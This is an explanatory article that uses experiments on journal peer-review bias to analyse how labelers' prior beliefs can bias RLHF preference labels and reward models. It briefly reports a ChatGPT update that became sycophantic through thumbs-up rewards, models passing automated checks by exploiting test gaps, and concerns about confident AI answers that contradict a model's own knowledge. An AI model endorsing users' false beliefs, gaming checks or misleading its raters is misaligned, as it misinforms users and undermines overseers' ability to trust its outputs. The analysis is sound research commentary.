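# What Peer Review Bias Research Shows About Belief-Confirming Preference Labels

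## Reviewing a paper and labeling a response

In peer review, scientific journals ask specialists to judge a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. Since the 1970s, researchers have run experiments on these reviewers. In several, including Mahoney's early and much-cited 1977 experiment, reviewers rated identical methods differently depending on whether the reported results agreed with their views. Preference labeling could be biased in the same way. AI companies ask people, and increasingly other AI models, to read two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers train models on large collections of these records, called preference labels. If labelers pick the response that agrees with what they already think, the model learns their opinions as well as their judgments of quality.

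A reviewer judges a research paper and a labeler judges model responses. The word "rater" covers both.

### What reviewers and labelers judge

A journal typically asks a reviewer to assess each part of a paper. The reviewer considers whether the question matters, whether anyone has already answered it, and whether the method could answer it, given the sample, comparison group and measurements. The reviewer also checks whether the paper reports its results in full and analyzes them properly, and whether the discussion claims more than the results support. The reviewer then recommends that the editor accept the paper, request revisions or reject it, and explains why. Some journals also ask for a score on each point. Researchers usually settle the method before anyone knows the result, so if the score for the method changes with the result, that change needs explaining.

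A labeler fills in a smaller form, which shows a prompt, two responses and a way to choose between them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revision dated November 2026) describes the usual format as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point version has a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie. Other projects collect a separate score for each response, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful), but developers mostly train on the comparison and keep the scores as supplementary information. Developers often discard the degree of preference too, treating both "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" as a preference for A.

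A label records only which of two responses the labeler preferred. Both may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less wrong one, or both may be right and differ only in clarity. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment" and say it does not directly measure quality. They write about tired or distressed labelers, and they present their account as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the description fits a labeler with strong opinions just as well.

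### From labels to a trained model

The standard way to use preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and has had some training in following instructions. They build a reward model from human labels, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

1. The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts.
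2. Labelers compare the responses and record which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward.
4. The main model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

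According to Lambert, the early recipe for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 in the last step. Later recipes use more data and more rounds of training. Tülu 3, whose full procedure is public, used about a million preference pairs.

The third step needs a rule for turning choices into numbers. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that response A beats response B in terms of their rewards, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

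$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change it.

Suppose 100 labelers compare the same two responses and 58 choose A. The gap that reproduces this split is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. A 75 percent preference would imply a gap of about 1.10, and a 90 percent preference about 2.20. Developers seldom collect 100 labels on one pair. Instead, they train the reward model on many pairs with one or a few labels each, and it learns which features of a response tend to go with being preferred.

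It does so by reducing a penalty, −ln σ(r<sub>chosen</sub> − r<sub>rejected</sub>), averaged over all the labels. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, the penalty for that pair is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Training therefore raises the reward of the responses labelers chose, regardless of their reasons. In the fourth step, the reward model replaces the labelers and scores every new answer. That step can also amplify a small bias in the labels, as the section "How biased labels change the trained model" explains.

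### Who supplies the labels

In 2026, labelers range from crowd workers to practicing lawyers. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". At the high end of pay, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, four fifths of them in the United States. These contractors use detailed lists of criteria to grade a model's attempts at jobs such as writing a financial memo or a legal brief.

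People like Ricardo Levario, a former elementary school teacher whom The Nation (2025) profiled, fall between the two. Levario was among the first 25 "super raters" whom the contractor GlobalLogic assigned to Google's AI products, and he often graded and rewrote AI responses. GlobalLogic's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which also reports Google's reply that the ratings help measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". So not everyone who grades responses is producing training labels, and outsiders often cannot tell which job a rater is doing.

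Users also supply labels, usually without thinking of it as labeling. *Expanding on Sycophancy*, OpenAI's 2025 account of a faulty ChatGPT update, disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI suspected that this change, combined with others, had helped make the model sycophantic, meaning prone to endorse users' beliefs, even false or unwise ones. An ordinary preference label compares responses, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response. The user who clicks also wrote the prompt and may have a stake in the answer.

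The cheapest labeler is an AI judge, a model that labels or scores another model's responses. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The claim about human labels describes an average over many people, and it holds only if their biases point in different directions. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels goes into their models, though Lambert reports that the companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

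### Where programs check the answer instead

For some tasks, developers no longer need anyone's preference. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, check a formal proof, look up a fact in a database or see who won a game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these as the domains of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The program's result is the reward, so there is no reward model to mislead. An answer can still pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting a gap in the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that this mostly can't be done for open-ended helpfulness.

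The two methods are now used together. DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, was trained at length on checkable problems, then went through a final stage that combined such problems with rewards from preference-trained models. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also treats checks as a complement to RLHF, and RLHF as still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

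This division of labor matters for bias. Automatic checks such as unit tests, which give the same result whoever runs them, have taken over many of the questions where a labeler's opinion could do the least harm. The tasks left to labelers include judging advice, summaries of disputed evidence, and answers to political and moral questions, where opinions differ and there is no answer key.

Rubrics fall in between. A rubric is a list of criteria, written for one particular prompt, that an AI judge applies point by point. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its first item, that the response names exactly five artifacts, can be checked just by counting. Another item, also marked as a hard rule, requires "a sense of intrigue and mystery", and two careful judges could easily disagree about whether a response meets it.

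### What makes a label belief-confirming

A preference label is belief-confirming if the labeler, shown the same two responses, would have chosen the other one had they held the opposite belief. Suppose a prompt asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Response A concludes that it does, and response B concludes that it does not. A labeler who believes that it does picks A. The label is belief-confirming if the same labeler would have picked B had they believed the opposite. If they would have rejected B either way, perhaps because it cites a study that does not exist, the label is not belief-confirming, even though it agrees with their belief, because the belief did not determine the choice.

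Nobody can tell from a single label which of these happened, because a labeler can't be rerun with the belief reversed. Researchers have to compare groups with different beliefs, or show people matched versions of a text that have the same method or reasoning but a different result or conclusion.

The definition also doesn't cover whether a prior belief should have decided the label, so a label can meet the definition without being a mistake. For example, a pharmacist who rejects a response because they know the dose it recommends is dangerous has let a belief decide the label, as we would want them to.

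In the 58 percent case, the cause of the votes matters even though it doesn't enter the reward calculation. Suppose A and B are equally good. Of the 100 labelers, 84 have no view on the subject and split evenly, 42 to 42. The other 16 pick A because they share its conclusion. A wins 58 to 42 and gets a reward 0.32 higher, just as it would if 100 neutral labelers had found it slightly better written. If eight of the 16 instead hold the opposite view and pick B, the vote is 50 to 50 and the gap disappears, although all 16 labels are still belief-confirming. The harm to the reward model therefore depends on both how many labels are decided by belief and how lopsided the labelers' beliefs are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the corresponding point about labelers' moods, that influences scattered around zero average out as the dataset grows, while a persistent lean in one direction remains no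 matter how much data is added.

### How the two tasks compare

Neither the reviewer nor the labeler can observe quality directly. A reviewer does not repeat the study and has to infer from a written account whether the researchers did it well. A labeler may be able to look up a few facts, but a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that take an expert to find. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn of AI systems whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though they contradict the systems' own knowledge. When quality is hard to see, raters rely more on their background knowledge, and their opinions influence the rating too.

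Both raters can also see the conclusion while they judge the reasoning. A paper's abstract gives the result before the reader reaches the method, and a model's response often opens with its answer, so the rater already agrees or disagrees when they start checking.

Both tasks also end in a single verdict that combines many criteria. A reviewer may reject a paper for a weak design, a dull question or an unwelcome finding, and a labeler may prefer a response for its accuracy, tone or length. Raters can therefore favor a conclusion they like without noticing, by giving more weight to whichever criterion supports it. Scoring each criterion separately makes this easier to spot, if someone checks the scores.

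A reviewer commonly spends hours on a paper, while a rater may have only minutes for a task. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a GlobalLogic rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. Under that pressure, it is tempting to judge a claim by whether it sounds right instead of checking whether it is. This is one rater's experience at one contractor, and other raters, such as lawyers paid $400 an hour, may well get more time.

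A reviewer normally judges one paper against a general sense of what the journal publishes, while a labeler compares two responses. This comparison could increase or reduce the labeler's bias. If the responses disagree, the labeler has to choose between their own side and the other. But each response can also show the labeler what the other left out, which a reviewer can't learn from a single paper.

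The two jobs differ even more in volume. Many researchers review a handful of papers a year, while a labeler who spends 15 minutes on each task can complete 160 in a 40-hour week. One labeler's convictions can therefore affect thousands of labels, and if a few people label most of the prompts on a topic, their views may shape much of what the reward model learns about it. But a project can also look for patterns in hundreds of judgments from one person, which an editor cannot do with a single report.

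Finally, a reviewer answers to an editor, who reads the reviewer's reasons, compares them with those of one or two other reviewers, and can discount a report that attacks a sound method because of the paper's result. The authors can also reply. Labeling projects do check their workers, often by measuring how much they agree with each other, but this doesn't catch bias from a belief the workers share. Some labeling screens, including one that Anthropic used in its early RLHF research, have had a box for notes. In the standard recipe, the reward model never receives those notes, only the prompt, the two responses and which one the labeler preferred.

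## Mahoney's 1977 experiment with journal reviewers

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) set out to keep a study's method the same and change only its result, to learn whether the result affects how reviewers judge the method. The psychologist invented a short research paper, wrote five versions and randomly assigned 75 reviewers, 15 to each version. The reviewers believed they were judging a real submission. As far as Mahoney knew, this was the first controlled experiment on journal reviewing.

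All 75 had been guest reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* in 1974. The journal promoted applied behaviorist psychology, which relies heavily on rewards, or "reinforcement", to change what people do. Mahoney therefore assumed that its reviewers believed in rewards, and he chose a topic on which evidence could support or contradict that belief. Critics had begun to argue that rewards can backfire, for example by leading a child who wins prizes for schoolwork to value the work less and lose interest once the prizes stop. According to Mahoney, almost all behaviorists denied this and said that rewards often increase interest.

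### The invented study

The paper described three groups of preschool children who could play with wooden puzzles or look at books while researchers recorded them on closed-circuit television. After two weeks of ordinary play, one group spent four weeks earning toy prizes for solving more puzzles. A second group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and a third had no access to either. After a six-week break, all three groups could use both again for four weeks, without prizes. The critics' claim is about what children do after the rewards end, so this follow-up was the main test of it.

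A graph showed the results as three curves, A, B and C. In the favorable version, curve A stood for the rewarded children, B for those without access, and C for those who had access but no prizes. For the unfavorable version, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of A and C, so that the same graph counted against rewards. The introduction, method and references stayed the same.

Mahoney's "positive" and "negative" versions both reported that rewards had an effect, though a modern reader might take "negative" to mean no effect. The two versions reported the same gap between the rewarded children and those who merely had access, but in opposite directions. So positive-outcome bias, a preference for studies that report an effect over studies that report none, can't easily explain why reviewers would treat them differently.

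A third version stopped after the method section. The last two had mixed results. Curve A was higher than curve C but seemed to be falling, so a reader could stress either the height or the slope. The discussion in one of these versions argued that rewards had not undermined the children's interest, and the discussion in the other argued that they had. Mahoney reversed the curve labels in about half the copies of each, since nobody could predict how reviewers would read such data. The favorable and unfavorable versions had no discussion section. Reviewers were told that any missing parts were still in preparation and that the editor would evaluate them separately.

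An associate editor of the journal approved the introduction and method beforehand. Half the references supported behavior modification and half criticized it. The manuscript named no authors, and the reviewers applied the journal's own criteria. Of the 75 reviewers, 67 replied, and many put considerable effort into their reviews. One wrote almost 2,000 words, and another did a statistical analysis of the fabricated data by hand. After Mahoney revealed the experiment, 57 of them filled in a questionnaire, and only four said they had been somewhat suspicious.

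### How the ratings changed with the results

Reviewers rated each part of the paper as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 and 6. Recommendations used the same numbers: 0 for rejection, 2 for acceptance with major revisions, 4 for acceptance with minor revisions and 6 for outright acceptance. These are the average scores:

| Version | Reviewers | Relevance | Method | Data presentation | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
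|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results | 12 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unfavorable results | 14 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 5.1 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, favorable discussion | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, unfavorable discussion | 14 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Reviewers rated the same method 4.2 on average when the results were favorable and 2.4 when they were unfavorable, roughly the difference between adequate and marginal. Their average recommendation fell from 3.2, between major and minor revisions, to 1.8, slightly worse than major revisions. Ratings of the topic's relevance hardly differed, which is some evidence that the harsher reviewers had not ended up in the unfavorable group by chance. But the relevance averages were all so near the top of the scale that a difference in harshness might not have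 shown.

The reviewers' written comments also differed. One reviewer of the favorable version called it "a very fine study", and another found little to criticize. A reviewer of the unfavorable version saw "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

Unfavorable results seem to have hurt the paper more than favorable results helped it. Reviewers who saw no results provide a rough baseline. Their average recommendation was 3.4, close to the 3.2 for favorable results and well above the 1.8 for unfavorable ones. The method ratings are less clear, because the no-results average, also 3.4, was about midway between the other two. The baseline is also imperfect because these reviewers were judging half a paper, and some recommended publication if the missing sections turned out to be as good.

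Manuscripts with mixed results fared worst, with average recommendations of 0.5 and 1.4 in the two groups. Reviewers complained that the data were too ambiguous to support a conclusion. The slant of the discussion made no detectable difference, and the version that argued against rewards scored slightly higher. With 13 and 14 reviewers in the groups, though, Mahoney could have missed a modest effect. These reviewers did not simply favor a paper for agreeing with them, and their objection to ambiguous data may have had nothing to do with their beliefs about rewards.

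### The accidental error

The manuscript contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The method section stated that the researchers had randomly divided eight children into triads, or groups of three, which is impossible. The intended number was 12, and the results sections included a table with data for 12 children. Anyone who saw results therefore had two clues to the error, while the no-results group had only one. (Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review, describes the contradiction as deliberate, but Mahoney's paper calls it a typographical error.)

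Three of the 12 reviewers who saw favorable results (25 percent) pointed out the problem, compared with ten of the 14 who saw unfavorable results (71.4 percent) and five of the 14 who saw no results (35.7 percent).

This comparison is in one way stronger evidence of bias than the ratings, because eight is not divisible by three whatever the study found. A low score for the method is easier to defend, since a reviewer might argue that a surprising result is a reason to suspect the method, an argument discussed in "When prior belief should count, and when it should not". The favorable and unfavorable groups had the same two clues, so if both had read equally carefully, about the same share should have caught the mistake. The natural explanation is that reviewers who disliked the result looked harder for faults than those who liked it. A reviewer can be biased in this way without making a single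 false criticism, because every fault listed in one paper may be real while faults in the other go unmentioned.

Mahoney could count only the reviewers who mentioned the error, which is a lower bound on how many noticed it, as Boudreau observes of a later experiment with planted errors. Reviewers about to recommend rejection have more reason to list every fault, so part of the gap may reflect what reviewers reported rather than what they noticed. The mixed-results groups gave the harshest recommendations and had both clues, yet only 53.8 percent of those given the favorable discussion and 28.6 percent of those given the unfavorable one mentioned the error. If hostility to a conclusion always led to closer reading, the last figure should have been higher.

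The groups of reviewers were also small. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a gap at least as large as the one between 25 and 71.4 percent would arise by chance just under 5 percent of the time if the results made no difference to whether reviewers spotted the error. If one more reviewer of the favorable version had mentioned the error, that probability would have been about 11 percent.

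### Method ratings and the verdict

Among the 26 reviewers who saw favorable or unfavorable results, ratings of the method correlated with recommendations at .94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Ratings of the data presentation correlated much less strongly with recommendations, at .56.

If reviewers based their verdict on the method, as they are supposed to, one would expect a correlation as high as .94. But the method was identical in both versions, and its rating still changed with the results, so at least some of the influence must have come from the results. A reviewer may have formed an overall impression first, partly from the findings, and then scored the method to match. Mahoney suggests such a "halo effect", in which reviewers rate the parts of a manuscript from one general impression instead of judging each separately, but notes that correlations cannot establish which rating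 influenced which.

A labeling project may collect separate scores for accuracy, reasoning and clarity in the hope of catching bias in the overall choice. But if labelers pick a favorite first, the separate scores will agree with that choice and seem to justify it.

### How much the reviewers agreed

Mahoney also asked the reviewers to predict how closely their ratings would match those of other reviewers. He compared these predictions with the actual agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean essentially none.

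| Criterion | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | .74 | −.07 | 0.14 |
| Method | .69 | .03 | 1.35 |
| Data presentation | .72 | .30 | 6.44 |
| Discussion | .72 | −.01 | not given |
| Scientific contribution | .72 | .30 | 5.78 |
| Recommendation | .72 | .30 | 6.69 |

Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, calls the experiment one of the best controlled studies of peer review. He notes that reviewers' verdicts closely tracked their ratings of the method (.94), but that the reviewers barely agreed on those ratings (.03). He thinks the low agreement is probably genuine, because the experiment controlled for differences between manuscripts that complicate the results of ordinary studies.

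That control makes the figures hard to interpret. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) explains that an intraclass correlation is high only if reviewers agree about each manuscript and also give different manuscripts quite different ratings. The manuscripts in Mahoney's experiment were five versions of one paper with the same method, so there were no differences in method for reviewers to agree on.

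The arithmetic confirms this. The F in the last column compares how much the average ratings differ between versions with how much individual reviewers differ within a version. If the version makes no difference, F should be about 1. The standard formula for the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive from the same two quantities, can be rewritten in terms of F and the number of reviewers per version, k:

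$$\text{agreement} = \frac{F - 1}{F + k - 1}$$

With k at about 13, the F of 1.35 for the method gives 0.35/13.35, or .03, and the F of 6.69 for the recommendation gives 5.69/18.69, or .30. The formula also reproduces the figures for relevance, data presentation and scientific contribution.

Perfectly fair reviewers would also have shown near-zero agreement on the method, because they would have given it about the same average score in every version. Agreement on the recommendation reached .30 because the results swayed reviewers in the same direction, especially against the mixed versions. So these agreement figures don't distinguish good reviewing from poor reviewing.

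Discussing whether training could improve agreement, Mahoney warns that reviewers could agree perfectly "by simply sharing the same ideological or methodological biases". Cicchetti explains that if everyone applies the same biased criterion, such as a preference for positive findings, the reliability of their ratings rises but the validity may fall. This warning applies directly to projects that check labelers by how often they agree.

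The spread of ratings within each group shows that Mahoney's reviewers disagreed a great deal. Among those who read the unfavorable version, the method ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with about 2.2 if each reviewer had picked one of the four options at random. The reviewers also expected more agreement than ordinary reviewing produces. They predicted .7, but when Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies covering 19,443 real manuscripts, they found an average agreement of .34, or .23 under a different statistical model.

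### How firm the finding is

The main comparison rests on 26 people. Dividing the 1.8-point difference in method ratings by its reported t statistic, 2.06, gives a standard error of about 0.87. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 0.05 to 3.55 points, or from almost nothing to more than half the scale. (The interval printed in the paper, 0.34 to 3.78, is centered on the t statistic instead of the difference, apparently by mistake.)

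The overall F test on the method ratings was not significant either. If the version had no effect, an F of 1.35 or more would occur about a quarter of the time. The difference between the favorable and unfavorable groups still counts as significant, because Mahoney had planned that comparison in advance, whereas the overall test checks for any difference among the five averages. Gonzalez, in the statistics textbook *Data Analysis for Experimental Design*, confirms that researchers can test planned comparisons directly, without a significant overall result. However, Mahoney made the same comparison on five ratings. Four differences were significant at the usual 5 percent level, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for making five tests. Such a correction is too severe for ratings this closely related, and all five differences are in the same direction. The result is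 suggestive, and it needed repeating with more people.

Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their work for one journal rather than asking them, and at least one comment casts doubt on the inference. A reviewer in the no-results group wrote that the only results worth publishing would be a decline among the rewarded children, the outcome behaviorists supposedly did not want to see. This reviewer may have doubted the behaviorist position, or may have held it and thought that only a surprising result was worth publishing. Boudreau argues that with mixed beliefs and such small groups, it is hard to tell bias from chance differences between the groups, especially as Mahoney published no comparison of the reviewers' backgrounds across groups. If the dissenters were spread evenly, they would have diluted the effect, and the true bias among convinced behaviorists would be larger than the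 averages suggest. If one group had a few more dissenters than another, the imbalance could instead have exaggerated the effect. Boudreau regards the experiment as "an important conceptual precursor" that shows confirmatory bias is possible but does not establish how large it is.

The experiment's most important gap on the question of belief is that Mahoney varied the results but not the reviewers' presumed belief. Psychologists who thought that rewards undermine interest might have scored the method higher when the rewarded children lost interest, which would have suggested that the reviewers' beliefs were the cause. If they had instead preferred the same version as Mahoney's reviewers did, the cause would more likely have been something in the results themselves, such as a pattern that most psychologists of the time found more plausible.

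## Later experiments on reviewers, and what they separate

Later researchers filled the gap in Mahoney's design by comparing reviewers who held opposite beliefs. Others compared studies that found an effect with studies that found none, or conventional subjects with unconventional ones. These experiments test three different biases, although people often treat them as evidence of a single one.

Suppose a reviewer who doubts telepathy receives a study that found no evidence of it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to rate a study higher when it agrees with one's beliefs, would raise the reviewer's rating. Positive-outcome bias would lower it because the study reports no effect. A bias against unconventional subjects would also lower it, by the same amount whether or not the study had found telepathy.

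Confirmation bias produces preference labels that confirm the labelers' beliefs, and these can cancel out if a project recruits labelers with opposing views. Recruiting this way would not correct a general bias toward positive findings, which labelers on both sides may share.

### Reviewers with opposite beliefs

In 1975, two years before Mahoney's paper, researchers sent referees a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student activists with that of other students. They had classed each referee as either more or less politically liberal. Half the copies had the two groups swapped in the results and discussion. The main results fit the researchers' prediction that referees' politics would affect how publishable they found the report. The referees knew they were taking part in a study but thought it was about a new evaluation form.

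Koehler (1993) studied scientists who disagreed more sharply, taking names from the mailing lists of parapsychological and skeptical organizations. He sent each person an invented study of extrasensory perception (ESP). It described a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" in mild sensory deprivation tries to pick up an image that a "sender" is looking at elsewhere. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), the study came in four main versions, which combined good or bad methods with positive or negative results. Differences in method included how the researchers randomized the images, how well they separated sender from receiver, and whether the judges were blind. Recipients answered nine questions on seven-point scales.

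Both groups gave higher ratings to studies whose results agreed with their beliefs. Positive-outcome bias cannot explain this, since the skeptics preferred the study that found no evidence of ESP. A prejudice against ESP as a subject cannot explain it either, because every version was about ESP.

MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reports that the effect was stronger among the skeptics than among the parapsychologists. That comparison is shaky because the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and few skeptics took part. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, of whom 38 and 30 percent replied, or about 74 and 39 people. Around ten skeptics therefore saw each of the four versions. Those who replied may also have cared more about ESP than those who did not.

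Besides disagreeing about ESP, parapsychologists and skeptics have different training and know different literatures, and either difference could affect how they judge a study's methods. Koehler addressed this in a separate experiment on 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. He gave them weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, on which nobody could have a prior opinion, and then showed them research of low or high quality. MacCoun reports that the students rated studies higher when the findings agreed with the beliefs they had been given, and that the effect was larger for strong beliefs. This is better evidence that belief itself affects the ratings, because the students had no history with either issue.

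In both of Koehler's experiments, agreement affected general verdicts on a study more than answers to specific, analytical questions about it. The raters may still have judged the specific points poorly. In the ESP experiment, they could also write comments, and the well-designed studies did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones.

An older experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) comes closer to what a labeler does, because each participant read two opposing studies. As MacCoun describes it, the researchers recruited 24 students who favored capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, and gave each student two invented studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. One study compared murder rates in different states, while the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. For half the students,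 the researchers swapped which design produced which result.

Students on each side thought better of whichever study supported their view, regardless of its design. When the comparison between states found that executions deter murder, one supporter of the death penalty praised how carefully the researchers had selected the states. When the same design found no deterrence, another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Each study came with a defense of its own method and a critique of the other, so the students saw the main objections to both. Seeing both sides did not make them even-handed, which is reason to doubt that comparing two responses will correct a labeler's bias by itself.

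MacCoun's review also offers a possible explanation, citing Edwards and Smith (1996), who found that people spend longer examining evidence against their beliefs than evidence for them, especially if they have strong emotional convictions about the issue. That fits the pattern in Mahoney's accidental error. But MacCoun adds that the bias is hard to replicate among people with moderate views. Lord and colleagues selected students from opposing camps, and Koehler used mailing lists to much the same effect, so neither experiment is a good guide to how an ordinary reviewer treats an ordinary paper.

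Even a belief much weaker than a position on the death penalty can affect how people judge a study. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. People whose expectation the report confirmed rated its methodology higher, and its results more important and interesting, than people whose expectation it contradicted. Adding an explanation of the findings changed how obvious and interesting people thought they were, but not how they rated the methodology. The participants had only made a prediction, roughly like a labeler who has a hunch about the answer to a prompt.

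In the largest experiment of this kind, conducted online, 711 academic psychologists each read an abstract about predicting 40 behaviors, such as drinking alcohol or being willing to share money. The predictors were either astrological factors or the "Big Five", a standard set of personality traits. The researchers also varied the quality of the method and whether the predictions succeeded. In the successful versions, the five main predictors worked for 15 of the 40 behaviors, and in the failed versions for only two. The psychologists tended to rate the research higher when the results fit their expectations, and in particular when astrology failed. Here too, confirmation bias favored the negative result, which is the opposite of what any general preference for positive results would do.

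### Positive results and null results

Reviewers, like most people who run studies, may hope for a finding even when they have no opinion on the question. Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested this with a fabricated trial of two antibiotic regimens. In the positive version, one regimen prevented infection better than the other. In the other, the two did equally well. Raloff notes in *Reviewers prefer positive findings* that this result would still have affected patient care. The researchers used identical method sections and planted the same errors in both versions. Two journals took part, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review.

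| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for the method | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Seeded errors reported per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Reviewers of the no-difference version scored the method only about 9 percent lower, but they reported twice as many errors.

Reviewers who want to reject a paper have more reason to list its faults, as with Mahoney's accidental error, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap here. Four in five reviewers of the no-difference version recommended publication. If they had reported errors at the same rate as reviewers of the positive version, the remaining fifth would have needed to report about 2.6 errors each, more than six times that rate, to bring the average to 0.85. Some of the reviewers who recommended the no-difference version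 probably read it more critically too.

The counts are low in both groups, which is common in such tests. Boudreau describes an experiment by Baxt and colleagues (1998) in which 203 reviewers assessed an invented migraine trial with ten major errors and failed to mention about two thirds of them. All the reviewers saw the same results, so the bias adds to a general tendency to miss mistakes.

The measured bias also differed between the two journals, which the combined figures don't show. Raloff reports that at one journal, 98 percent of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71 percent recommended the other, with 55 reviewers in each group. At the second journal, the trend was similar but not statistically significant, and the combined percentages imply a gap of about five points.

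Emerson and colleagues did not ask the reviewers what result they expected. If most reviewers thought the regimen would help, confirmation bias could have produced the same results. Nearly every experiment on positive-outcome bias has this weakness, because researchers usually test treatments that they and their colleagues think might work.

Elson, Huff and Utz found a smaller effect in an experiment they published as *Metascience on Peer Review*. While organizing a psychology conference in 2015, they added an invented abstract to the real submissions. They varied whether its main result was statistically significant and whether it described an original study or a replication. Neuroskeptic reports in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* that the 127 reviewers scored the significant version about one point higher out of ten (p = 0.039) and showed no preference for original work.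 Elson and colleagues thought it unlikely that a bias of this size had noticeably changed which submissions the conference accepted.

Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who had been the conference's keynote speaker, passes on two reasons for caution. The abstracts had at most 300 words, which may have exaggerated the effect by leaving reviewers little to go on besides the result. But the division of psychologists behind the conference was unusually keen on open science, and its members may have been more alert to publication bias than most, which would have reduced the effect.

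The most detailed evidence comes from economics. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of studies, varying the size of the main effect but not the sample or the standard error. In one description, researchers gave $8,000 each to half of 1,188 students from low-income families to test whether it helped them finish a bachelor's degree. In one version, the grant raised the completion rate by 6.6 percentage points, which was statistically significant. In the other, it raised the rate by 1.1 points, which was not. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so the two estimates were equally precise.

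The economists estimated that studies with null results had a 14.1-percentage-point lower chance of publication than the same studies with significant results, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated the null-result studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality. The publication estimate is partly a prediction of what other people will do, so the quality rating is the better measure of the economists' own bias. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did, which suggests that experience doesn't remove the bias. However, only 3.4 percent of the economists whom Chopra and colleagues invited took part.

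Some of this bias seems to come from a mistake in statistical reasoning. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers judged null results to be 1.27 standard deviations less precisely estimated than significant ones, although the precision was the same. They may have taken "not significant" to mean "not informative", a mistake a rater can make without having a view on the question.

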